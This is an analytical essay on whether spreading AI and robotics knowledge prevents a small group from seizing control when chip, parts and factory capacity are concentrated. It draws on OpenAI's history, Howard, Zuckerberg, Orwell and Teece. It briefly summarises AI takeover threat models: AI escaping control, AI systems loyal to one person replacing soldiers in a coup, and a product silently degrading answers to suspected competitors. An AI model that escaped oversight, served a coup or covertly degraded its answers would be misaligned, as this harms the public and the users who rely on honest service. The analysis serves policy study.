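# Does spreading AI and robotics knowledge stop a small group from taking control when factories and supply chains are concentrated?

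## What the question asks: knowledge, capacity and control

Artificial intelligence and robotics could let a small number of people do work, including police and military work, that now requires a great many people to cooperate. One common proposal for keeping that power out of a few hands is to publish the knowledge behind it, such as research papers, software, trained AI models and blueprints for machines. The spread of knowledge, designs or tools from their first holders to many others is called *diffusion*. Critics of the proposal answer that knowledge is only part of what is needed to build a machine, and that a few firms and countries hold much of the rest, chiefly chips, parts and factories. The dispute spans economics, military studies and AI policy, and participants often mean different things by "knowledge", "capacity" and "control".

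Suppose anyone can download the complete plans and software for a capable robot, but three firms own every plant in the world that can make its motors, magnets and chips. How useful are the plans to everyone else?

Someone who has read the plans can repair a robot she already owns, look for hidden faults in its software, improve the design, and start on a fourth plant knowing exactly what it must produce. But she cannot get a new robot next month unless the firms sell her the parts. If the firms make parts for 100,000 robots a year, at most 100,000 new robots can be built each year, however many people have read the plans. The firms also choose who can buy the parts. Economists call such plants a *complementary asset*, meaning something needed to turn an idea into a product.

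Small changes to the story change the answer. If an ordinary workshop could make all the parts, the plans would be worth nearly as much as a robot. If a fourth plant took six months to build, the three firms would have little more than a head start. Much of the disagreement about public knowledge is about which version of the story is closest to the real world.

### What copies easily and what does not

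The robot's plans are *codified knowledge*, which people can write down and copy, such as papers, code and blueprints. *Tacit know-how* is skill that people gain by doing a task, and written instructions convey it only in part. The plans may give the exact composition of a magnet and still leave out what an experienced furnace operator does when a batch starts to go wrong. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* traces the idea to Michael Polanyi's work of 1966 and places much knowledge on a range between what nobody can articulate and what is fully written down. Economists have also disagreed over the terms, and Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to them in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. One reason for caution is that the boundary can shift, since some know-how stays unwritten only because nobody has yet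 had a reason to write it down.

AI allows more kinds of ability to be copied. A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts over many examples until the model does its task well. Most of these numbers are *weights*, which set how strongly the parts of the network influence one another. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every such model is open source, a stricter label that also covers things like code and training data. The report's glossary includes models that take in camera images and spoken or written instructions and return motor commands to a robot. Such a model stores part of a manual skill in a file that can be copied exactly. Ability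 can also spread without the file through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, giving it much of the stronger model's ability at low cost.

Running a model takes *compute*, the processing power that AI needs, which in practice means advanced chips and the electricity to drive them. Training a model uses compute once, and inference uses it again every time the model answers a question or steers a machine. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the compute for inference depends on the size of the model and how many copies are running. They judged that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute, although one training run uses far more than one answer. The weights of an open model therefore resemble the plans in the thought experiment, because copying the file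 costs almost nothing but each running copy needs its own share of the chips. Sastry and colleagues call trained models and algorithms non-rivalrous, since one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, whereas chips are rivalrous because only one party can have a given chip.

### Capacity, money and chokepoints

*Productive capacity* is the plant, tools, parts, energy and labour that determine how many machines an actor can make in a year. Money can often buy capacity, but not when the seller refuses or when nobody can make more of the item in time at any price. Renting gives an actor capacity only for as long as the owner keeps selling it. Most AI developers are in this position, according to Sastry and colleagues, because they rent their computing hardware from cloud companies.

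A *supply chain* is the sequence of steps from raw material to finished product. Firms near the raw material are upstream, and firms near the final user are downstream. A *chokepoint* is a stage with so few suppliers that one of them can stop the rest. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint that measures the supply chain behind AI, uses an index that adds the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and the three firms of the thought experiment would score about 3,300 if they were of equal size. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu puts the use of leading AI models at about 1,150 and advanced packaging, a step in assembling AI chips, at 8,100. Having few sellers does not prove that any of them has power, because buyers may have a substitute, but Akimitsu argues that steps like packaging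 have few or no substitutes.

His preprint also explains why the distinction between capacity and money matters at a chokepoint. An upstream input usually makes up a small share of the final product's cost, so if the price of a robot's magnets tripled, the robot would cost slightly more and the buyer would pay. On his argument, the danger is losing the supply of magnets altogether.

The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar distinction in an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT (2023). If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese firms would pay more and buy it elsewhere. But a global bank that loses access to the system for clearing dollar payments has no alternative and can no longer operate as a global bank. Only the dollar-clearing system is a chokepoint in the sense that matters for this dispute.

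### Stocks, flows and fielded machines

The number of robots in service on a given day is a stock. The number that factories deliver in a year is a flow. Machines wear out, break and get shot at, so a stock lasts only if a flow replaces the losses. With steady output, the stock settles at the yearly output multiplied by the average working life in years:

stock = output per year × average life

In the thought experiment, factories make 100,000 robots a year. If a robot lasts five years on average, the world can keep 500,000 in service. If war cuts the average life to six months, the same factories can sustain only 50,000. If the firms cut off a country that already owns 500,000 robots and loses a fifth of its remaining robots each year, it will have about 164,000 left after five years. These figures are invented, but the relation between production, losses and stock is real. An embargo on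 parts therefore doesn't disarm a country overnight, but even a large stock shrinks if its owner can't replace losses. The faster a conflict destroys robots, the more it favours whoever controls their production.

A design becomes a useful machine only when someone builds it and fields it. *Fielded machines* are robots, drones or running AI copies that their owner has built, supplied, maintained and put to use. An army with 10,000 drones but batteries for only 2,000 can fly 2,000 at a time. Published knowledge helps most with design. It helps with manufacture to the extent that the know-how is written down. In the field, it helps a good deal with repair, but it can't supply missing batteries.

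### What "control" can mean

In competition law, control means power over a market. Hovenkamp, in the Network Law Review, describes the test that underlies the use of market shares: a firm has this power if it can raise the price by cutting its own output, which it cannot do if competitors can readily make more. Even this mild form of control therefore depends heavily on rivals' capacity. The US Department of Justice observed in a 2008 report, which it later withdrew, that courts finding monopoly power had seen a market share of at least half and typically much more. Hovenkamp cites the judge's remark in the 2025 case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, that the US Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%. A firm with such power can overcharge its customers, but it cannot arrest them, and a court can order its break-up.

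Military superiority is the ability to beat a particular opponent in a particular fight. How much of it a group needs depends on what the group wants. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research organisation's study, notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Writers on AI risk call the other extreme a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as enough superiority for complete world domination. The entry adds that the superiority required changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that domination may be much harder than destruction.

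The gravest meaning of taking control is *monopolising control*, in which a small group gains power that no rival, institution or population can check or reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a related term, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be an elected world government, so a singleton need not be the rule of a few. Monopolising control also need not be worldwide. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a world of several AI powers, none able to overpower the others, in which each can still repress its own population beyond hope of revolt. In that world, diffusion would preserve the balance between states but would not help the people living under any of those governments.

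### Who might hold it

The feared "small group" can be a clique, a company or a state, and each has different things to overcome. (A state is hardly small, but the few who direct it may be.)

A clique is a handful of people inside a larger body. Forethought names leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officers as the most likely candidates. Its main point is that even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders, and that AI systems loyal to one person could make them unnecessary. Forethought states that this would require AI far more capable than what existed when the study was published. Such a clique could take control without owning any factories, but the people or systems that run the factories and weapons would have to obey it.

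A company may own the factories and still lack an army, courts and any accepted right to rule. Dario Amodei, who wrote the essay on rival AI powers, ranks AI companies last of four groups he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are strong in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He ranks them last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them or would arouse suspicion. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and so has an interest in this ranking, but his reason does not depend on that interest. He also does not treat the risk from companies as small. Fortune (2026) reports that he is uncomfortable with a concentration of power in the industry that came about "almost overnight, almost by accident".

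A state already has the police and the army, and it can command plants it does not own. In *Weaponized interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how states use their position in global networks to deny adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Amodei raises the possibility that a government might expropriate the data centres on its soil.

Because of these differences, an argument about one holder may fail for another. Public robot designs could check a company if a government with its own factories decides to compete. They would do less for citizens whose government controls every factory in the country. Even many separate factories offer little protection against a clique if they all take orders from the same office.

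### The two claims and what they turn on

Supporters of diffusion claim that if everyone has the knowledge behind AI and robots, no small group can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Critics of this view claim that whoever owns the scarce things that knowledge cannot replace decides how many machines exist and who gets them. In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, Slater and Masiello (2023) found a similar split in the debate over AI markets and thought both sides were too sure of themselves. Both are policy consultants, and Slater spent fifteen years in Google's policy team. Their example of Android gives supporters of diffusion reason for caution, because the phone operating system is open source and the mobile market is still concentrated. The example concerns only market power, however, and the larger dispute depends on four questions.

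The effect of spreading knowledge depends on whether designs or factories are scarce. Publishing good designs removes the bottleneck if they are rare and factories are plentiful. If factories are scarce, publication leaves the bottleneck in place and may make owning a factory more valuable, since more people want what it makes. The scarce input can differ between a chatbot, a humanoid robot and a small drone, and it can change from one year to the next.

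Others can eventually copy any factory, but timing matters because the leader could use its lead to do something they cannot undo before they finish. A ten-year delay might therefore be harmless in an ordinary market but fatal in a war.

The argument for worrying about concentrated factories assumes that the side with more machines usually wins. Forethought imagines AI companies running millions or billions of copies of their systems by 2030, if AI by then matches the human brain in computing efficiency. But if a few machines are enough to make an attack too costly, a country with one modest plant may be safe. If quality matters more than numbers, a secret design could beat a larger fleet, and publishing knowledge would matter more than the critics think.

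Courts, legislatures, workers or a head of state may be able to tell the owners of capacity what to do. Where an elected government restrains the three firms, nobody monopolises control, but that is because of the government and its laws, and the published plans may have had little to do with it. The number of owners can also mislead, because three firms check one another if they are in rival countries but amount to a single owner if they all answer to one ruler.

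## The argument that spreading knowledge prevents dominance

The case for public knowledge as a safeguard against domination has four premises:

1. A small group can dominate others only by knowing how to do something that they don't.
2. Publishing that knowledge removes the advantage.
3. People who have the knowledge can act on it.
4. Many capable actors check one another, so none gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

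Publication prevents dominance if all four conditions hold. First, secret knowledge must be the group's only route to dominance, because a group that could also dominate by owning all the factories would keep its power after losing its secrets. Second, publication must remove the group's advantage. It may not if the plans leave out practical skills, such as a furnace operator's, or if the leader has a better design by the time anyone has learned the old one. Third, other people must be able to act on what they learn, and a person with robot plans but no motors can't. Fourth, those people must keep one another in check, which requires actors of roughly similar strength who don't simply line up behind the strongest.

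People who make the argument lean on different premises, and some of them doubt that knowledge is enough to act on.

### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI (2015) began as a non-profit laboratory whose founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. They promised to encourage their researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. The original statement was more cautious than the text now on the company's website. It said AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", which left the founders room to hold some work back. That wording appears in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day as the statement, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later.

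OpenAI's two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. Levy asked whether a villain could use what OpenAI gave away. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or the villain got hold of it. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", as *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) reports.

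Altman's answer relies mostly on mutual checking. But he also assumes that anyone who can download an AI can run it at a scale that would matter against a villain with a data centre.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected mainly that powerful AI might escape everyone's control, which is a different danger from a small group taking control. But the parable that opens his essay is also relevant to factories. In an imagined 1920, the world's elites fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb by cornering the supply of uranium, which is rare. Their physicists find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car, although a small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. The elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Publishing the design removes the threat of monopoly only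 because everyone can get the parts, which is also why the world is destroyed. If the bomb had still needed uranium, the owner of the mines would have remained about as powerful as before.

Alexander also imagined a careless developer who downloads a careful rival's plans and runs them on his own supercomputer. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had a similar worry. In an email quoted in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he wrote that if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, open-sourcing everything would make things easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". In both cases publication helps whoever already owns the most machines, and widens the gap it was supposed to close, but only if that owner lacked the knowledge beforehand.

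The founders worried about money from the start. In an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wanted to announce far more than $100 million so that the project would not look hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and they announced $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It also reports that in early 2017 its leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, because advanced AI would take "vast quantities of compute". In July 2017, Sutskever wrote in an email, which OpenAI later released, that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough in the end. The leaders decided to create a for-profit company to raise the money.

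OpenAI's 2024 account also includes an email in which Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the account while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to choose emails that helped its case. But the company clearly did become less open. In 2023, a friend at OpenAI laughed when Greenspun asked whether he could download the source code and tinker with it.

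OpenAI's history is evidence against the premise that people who have the knowledge can act on it. Its staff included some of the best researchers in the field, but within about two years the shortage that most worried its leaders was of computing power. This history can't show that the founding plan would have failed, because OpenAI never carried it through.

### Howard's case against a licensed elite

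Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a much fuller case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He begins from the fact that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be built so that harmful use is impossible. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chat window, while the company's staff keep the full model, which they can study, retrain and use for anything they like.

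Howard argues that if AI then becomes enormously powerful, the gap between these insiders and everyone else would be too large to last. Companies and governments with the money would train their own models, while others would steal the weights or look for jobs that give them access. Society would divide into "haves" and "have-nots", and the governments that are supposed to supervise the companies may be among the have-nots. He proposes that society instead ask, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?", as reformers once asked about education and the vote. Bad people would misuse open models, but he expects most people to use them to create and protect.

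Howard's argument depends on all four premises, and unlike OpenAI's founders he gives reasons to think people can act on what they know. He estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, cost perhaps $100 million, which a large company or most governments could afford. People with less money could pool their hardware. Gaming computers have the same kind of graphics chips that developers use to train AI, and in 2023 he wrote that more of this computing power was being used worldwide for games than for AI. Gamers could install a small program and lend their machines to a shared training run, as volunteers had already lent theirs to scientific projects such as Folding@Home.

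The $100 million figure is out of date. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He supports openness, and he co-founded Databricks, a software company with a business interest in open models. Howard allowed for rising costs, noting that one start-up had just raised $1.3 billion, mostly to buy chips. He thought hundreds of companies could still train a model at that price. A world where hundreds of companies and governments can do this is much safer from a single ruler than one where only three can, though not everyone in it would have the full power of AI.

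Howard also describes how a lead can reinforce itself. People with full access to a good model can use it to build a better one, and a company like Google can add its own data, chips and data centres. Open weights would give outsiders the model but not those other resources. Howard warns of a return to a feudal society in which compute, by then the most valuable commodity, is "owned by an elite few". He blames regulation for that outcome, but high costs alone could cause it, even without a licensing requirement, and publishing models doesn't directly prevent that.

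His point about supervision is stronger. A government inspector who sees only the chat window can't tell what the company's staff can do with the model. An inspector who has the weights can find out. This takes only enough hardware to run a copy or two, far less than the company needs to serve millions of customers.

### When leaders have no reason to share

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is less hopeful that knowledge will spread by itself. In his essay "Balance of Power" (30 December 2025), he grants that economies of scale concentrate power because larger players get more out of each additional dollar or machine, so their leads tend to grow. He concludes that society has to compel diffusion, since the leaders won't choose it.

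Compelling firms to share their technology repairs a weakness in the second premise. Publication can remove an advantage only if someone publishes, and the leader has the most to lose by doing so. A law could order a robot maker to release its blueprints or to let other firms' parts fit its machines. But if motors are the scarce item, rivals with the blueprints would still have to wait for motors, so the law would also have to make the factory sell them. Enforcing such a law takes a powerful actor, usually a state, and a state may itself be the small group that people have reason to fear.

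Companies have made a more commercial version of the argument. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, had 235 company signatories according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories argue that open-weight models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and that customers who can run a model on their own machines avoid depending on one provider. They expect the resulting competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and they ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by not restricting open models too early. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied three days later, warning that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones.

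Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run AI models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent those chips out. These firms earn money whichever model a customer picks, and a customer who pays nothing for the model can spend more on hardware. Free models would also cost these firms less than free chips would, though their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

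The signatories are writing about market competition, so their argument doesn't need the premise that dominance comes only from secret knowledge. They also ask the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, which suggests they don't think the weights are enough. *Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the political economy of open AI, had already found that the most open systems let outsiders reuse, extend and to some degree audit powerful models, but don't by themselves bring democratic access or meaningful competition.

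### Zuckerberg's lawyer, security expert and business

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the broadest version of the argument in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He expects people to be using "superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability, within a few years. In an interview for *Zuckerberg*, Axios' report on the essay, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others raise. He proposes giving everyone superintelligence so that people and institutions with competing interests check one another.

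He has a large commercial stake in that remedy. Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, notes in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Meta told investors to expect $130 to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026. Daly reads the essay as a justification for that spending.

Zuckerberg supports his case with three thought experiments, each comparing a world where one party has superintelligence with one where everyone does. The first comparison is easy to accept. The outcome is less clear when everyone has the same model but some people can afford much more compute. One person may run a single copy for an hour while another runs a thousand copies for a month.

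If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win in court even when she was in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects justice to become fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. This is plausible for a small case. If a dispute between a tenant and a landlord turns on 300 pages of letters and receipts, one copy of the AI lawyer can read them all for the tenant, and the landlord gains little from having a thousand copies read the same pages. But in a large commercial case, the richer side could produce a million pages of documents and a new motion every morning, and the poorer side might run out of compute before it had answered them. Daly predicts this kind of "automated attrition" and says that giving both sides AI lawyers makes the fight more expensive without changing who wins. The claim about who wins seems too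 strong, since a tenant who now has no lawyer would surely gain from having one. The result depends a good deal on whether the judge limits how much each side can file. With such limits, extra compute soon stops helping, and equal access to the model gives the two sides close to equal power.

In computer security, by contrast, knowledge has a real advantage over hardware. Zuckerberg argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, people would find and fix the weaknesses and all systems would become safer. One well-equipped team can find a flaw in a widely used program and send the repair to everyone, including small businesses with almost no compute. But a program that only one hospital uses gets no such help, and an attacker with more compute than the hospital may find the flaw first. Daly adds that attackers choose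 the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time.

Zuckerberg's own answer to misuse is that defenders (he chiefly means the police and the military) will have more compute and so get much more intelligence out of "the same models", and that in some cases they'll have better models too. This may well keep criminals in check. But it means that the same model gives more power to people with more compute, and that safety depends on the right people having more. If the small group to fear is the government, its lead in compute is part of the danger.

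The business example gives the least support to equal access. If a single firm had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others. If every firm had it, Zuckerberg expects a livelier economy with many more small companies, including one-person studios that design custom toys or furniture. But no judge limits how much work a business can usefully do, and a firm that earns more can buy more compute and use it to earn more again. A toy studio's owner may design as well as a large manufacturer, but the manufacturer has the moulding machines, the warehouses and the contracts with shops. When every firm has equally good designs, customers choose on other grounds, such as price and delivery, so complementary assets matter more than before.

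### Auctioning the extra compute

Zuckerberg accepts that compute will always be finite, however intelligent AI becomes. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to sell additional compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". The auction is meant to give every buyer the lowest possible price and to direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

Daly objects that an auction gives compute to whoever pays the clearing price, the price at which demand equals supply. For example, if one block of compute were for sale, a mother might bid her last $200 to investigate her child's rare illness, while an investment fund might bid $2,000 to make a slightly better trade. The fund would get the compute because it bid more, but most people wouldn't say the trade was more valuable. When buyers have very different amounts of money, a high bid may reflect wealth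 as much as need. Daly also points out that if intelligence became truly abundant, there would be nothing left to auction.

An auction keeps prices low when demand is low, and it gives Meta less room to favour its friends than private deals would. The free version would also give everyone some access, which might be all the tenant with 300 pages needs. But Zuckerberg doesn't say how much compute the free version will include, and Meta would decide both that amount and how much to sell. Under this arrangement, which Daly compares to a terminal connected to "the king's computer", Meta would keep its power.

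The comparison fits Meta's hosted service better than its open models, because people who use the hosted service depend on Meta for both the model and the hardware. Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer with the essay, and according to Axios it plans to release a version of a larger one, Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone who has downloaded a model and has the hardware to run it can keep using it whatever Meta later decides.

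In a passage on biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg proposes that governments limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, because he expects it to be easier to control "physical components than the spread of knowledge". He doesn't apply this point to AI itself. But if it holds generally, it weakens the premise that people who have the knowledge can act on it, since whoever controls the components can stop them.

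In his essay, Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. He also supports American export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign laboratories. The controls would achieve little if those laboratories could use copied knowledge without the chips. He therefore treats shared knowledge as a source of power for Meta's users, but relies on restricting physical inputs to keep power from America's rivals.

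### A more modest version

The argument can succeed even if spreading knowledge doesn't make everyone equal. It would be enough if published knowledge kept rivals able to enter a market, inspect the leader's product, repair what they own, and leave a supplier who treats them badly. Each of these takes some capacity, but usually much less than matching the leader.

A company that starts with an open model can enter the market without first spending billions on training. It still needs hardware to serve its customers, but it can begin with a little and rent more as it grows. An incumbent that knows this has a reason to keep its prices down even before a rival appears. Konwinski offers the internet as a precedent. Engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee published the rules for connecting networks and websites, which let entrepreneurs start businesses without a telephone company's permission.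 But those entrepreneurs could rent or buy ordinary computers, so the precedent is weak evidence about a market where machines are scarce.

Inspection is less demanding still because, as Howard argues, outsiders who have the model can look for faults and hidden behaviour that they would miss through a chat window. Inspection also limits what the owners can do in secret. But an inspector who finds something alarming needs a court, a regulator or an angry public to act on it.

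In the earlier example, a country owned 500,000 robots, lost a fifth of its remaining robots each year, and had about 164,000 left five years after an embargo. If public repair manuals and open software cut the yearly loss to a tenth, it would have about 295,000 left. The manuals can't replace a burnt-out motor, but they would give the country more time to find another supplier or build a plant. Software is easier to repair because a patch needs no parts. Zuckerberg reports that companies dealing with recent security incidents, such as the one at the AI platform Hugging Face, used open models to patch vulnerabilities.

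The ability to leave matters most when a supplier changes the terms. Konwinski recalls that Anthropic was criticized in 2026 for a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. A user running an open model on her own machine would not have had to rely on complaints, because no one could have changed the model without her knowledge. People who stay with a closed service also benefit if the company knows they could leave.

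This version of the argument is much harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on the claim that dominance comes only from secret knowledge, and it requires only a few rivals with moderate capacity, whereas Howard hoped for a world of equals. It applies best to a company that fears losing customers. It applies less well to a government with an army of robots, which has no customers to lose and whose citizens may not be able to leave.

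Customers also need another source of hardware. Someone who downloads an open model to escape one cloud company must buy hardware or rent it from another company, and if the few owners of advanced chips all refuse her, she can't run the model at a useful speed. Konwinski's proposal for a "research commons" partly addresses this problem. The commons would have public and philanthropic money and frontier-scale compute, and scientists could work there on the most advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. Under the modest version of the argument, it wouldn't need to, as long as the commons could keep operating when those companies withdrew their help. But Konwinski also counts on companies to contribute to the commons, and it would have to get its chips from the same few suppliers as they do.

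## The reply that the scarcest input decides

Critics of the case for diffusion can grant that secrets leak and that publication speeds this up. But they doubt that spreading knowledge changes much when the people who learn how to make something lack the factories to make it. George Orwell made a short version of this argument about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

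In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay of 19 October 1945, Orwell complained that newspapers had printed many diagrams of protons and neutrons but hardly anything on how hard the bombs were to make. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had assumed that only the physics was hard, and that almost anyone could have a bomb once physicists had worked it out. Orwell thought that would have made small states the equals of great ones and cost governments much of their power over individuals. But President Truman's remarks implied that making a bomb took an enormous industrial effort, which only three or four countries could manage.

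Orwell concluded from this that, with some exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. People could make a flintlock musket almost anywhere, and he credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it. Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans got enough rifles to fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. He counted only five states that could wage war on a grand scale by 1939, and only three by 1945.

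The Tibetans did not need their own rifle factory. So many countries made rifles that if one seller refused, a buyer could try another or a smuggler. Orwell's rule is therefore partly about the price of a weapon and the number of independent sellers.

He expected the Soviet Union to have the secret of the bomb within a few years, but he did not think this would free anyone. He predicted that two or three "monstrous super-states", unable to conquer one another, would tacitly agree not to use the bomb against each other and would go on ruling everyone else. Knowledge would spread to the few states with the industry to use it, which would prevent a single world ruler but leave "subject peoples and oppressed classes" with even less hope of revolt.

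Orwell generalised the rule from a handful of cases and did not test it against others. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) also points out that he did not ask what happens when one of the super-states collapses. A state can own all the factories it needs to make its weapons and still collapse for other reasons.

### Teece on who profits from an invention

The economist David Teece noticed a similar pattern in business, where a product's inventor often loses the market to a firm that copied it. He explained why in a 1986 paper, which he later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*.

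His best-known example is the CT scanner, which makes cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at EMI, a British company that also made records and electronics, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than hospitals' usual equipment, so hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI was not set up to provide this and was slow to see that it mattered. General Electric and a firm called Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff and reputation to support it. Once the scanner was on the market, both companies could take it apart and copy its main features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979, and that year the failure of the scanner business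 forced EMI to sell itself to another company.

Teece's explanation depends on how easy the idea is to copy and what else a firm needs to sell it. If patents or secrecy keep imitators away, the inventor has time to build or buy the complementary assets. If copying is easy, success depends on who already has them. Some of these assets are generic, such as the general-purpose equipment that can make most of a running shoe, where only the moulds for the sole are special. Others are specialised, meaning that they suit one product and would lose most of their value if it failed. Firms hesitate to build specialised assets for someone else, so an inventor can't easily obtain them by contract. In the rare case where established firms have an airtight monopoly over specialised assets and the idea is easy to copy, Teece thought all the profit might go to those firms.

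Publishing a robot's plans makes the idea as easy to copy as possible. In Teece's theory, the advantage then moves from whoever has the best design to whoever owns the specialised plant. AI already has owners of this kind who welcome publication. The chip company Nvidia, for example, has committed $26 billion to building its own open models, according to Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026).

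But EMI lost a market, and nobody gained unchecked power. Hospitals could still choose between at least two sellers. Teece thinks EMI could probably have partnered with a company like Siemens, which had the skills it lacked, so its failure was partly its own fault. The case is good evidence that an invention alone doesn't keep its inventor ahead, but much weaker evidence that the owners of complementary assets become impossible to challenge.

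### Output as knowledge times capacity

A simple formula expresses what Orwell and Teece have in common:

output = A × K

K is the amount of capacity an actor has, such as the number of its factories. A is how much each unit of capacity produces, given what the actor knows. Suppose a small country has excellent robot designs and one factory (A = 4, K = 1), while a large country has poor designs and ten factories (A = 1, K = 10). If A is measured in thousands of robots per factory per year, the small country makes 4,000 robots a year and the large one makes 10,000.

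Now the small country publishes its designs. Both countries then have A = 4, and robot output becomes 4 against 40. The small country's output hasn't changed, but its rival's has risen from two and a half times that amount to ten times. Publication has widened the gap because the country with most of the factories had lacked the knowledge.

If the large country had the good designs to begin with, publication would narrow the gap. Output would start at 40 against 1 and end at 40 against 4. In general, the ratio between two actors' outputs is the ratio of their knowledge multiplied by the ratio of their capacity:

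(A₁ ÷ A₂) × (K₁ ÷ K₂)

Complete diffusion sets the first bracket to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the final ratio is ten to one in both stories.

Supporters of diffusion can use the same formula. They care whether a small group can dominate everyone else combined, and everyone else may have a lot of capacity in total. Suppose ten small countries have one factory each and poor designs, while a large country has ten factories and good designs. The small countries together make 10 units, and the large country makes 40. Once the small countries have the good designs, they also make 40. Sharing knowledge then produces a balance of power, provided the ten countries act together and the large one can't buy some of them off.

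The formula can also allow for growth. Suppose each country adds capacity every year equal to a tenth of its output. With A = 4, capacity grows by 40% a year, and with A = 1 it grows by 10%. If the large country starts with ten factories to a small country's one and keeps its designs secret, after five years it has about 54 factories and the small country has 1.6, a ratio of more than thirty to one. If it publishes the designs from the start, both grow by 40% a year and the ratio stays at ten to one. Publication is a considerable benefit because it stops the large country from pulling further ahead in relative terms, but the small one doesn't catch up.

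K doesn't show that a factory needs many inputs at once. A country with enough chips for 200,000 robots, enough motors for 50,000 and enough batteries for 30,000 can build only 30,000 robots. More chips would add nothing, and whoever sells the batteries, the scarcest input, decides whether the total rises or falls. The formula also assumes that everyone who reads a design can use it equally well, but using a design takes tacit know-how, and newcomers usually have less of it.

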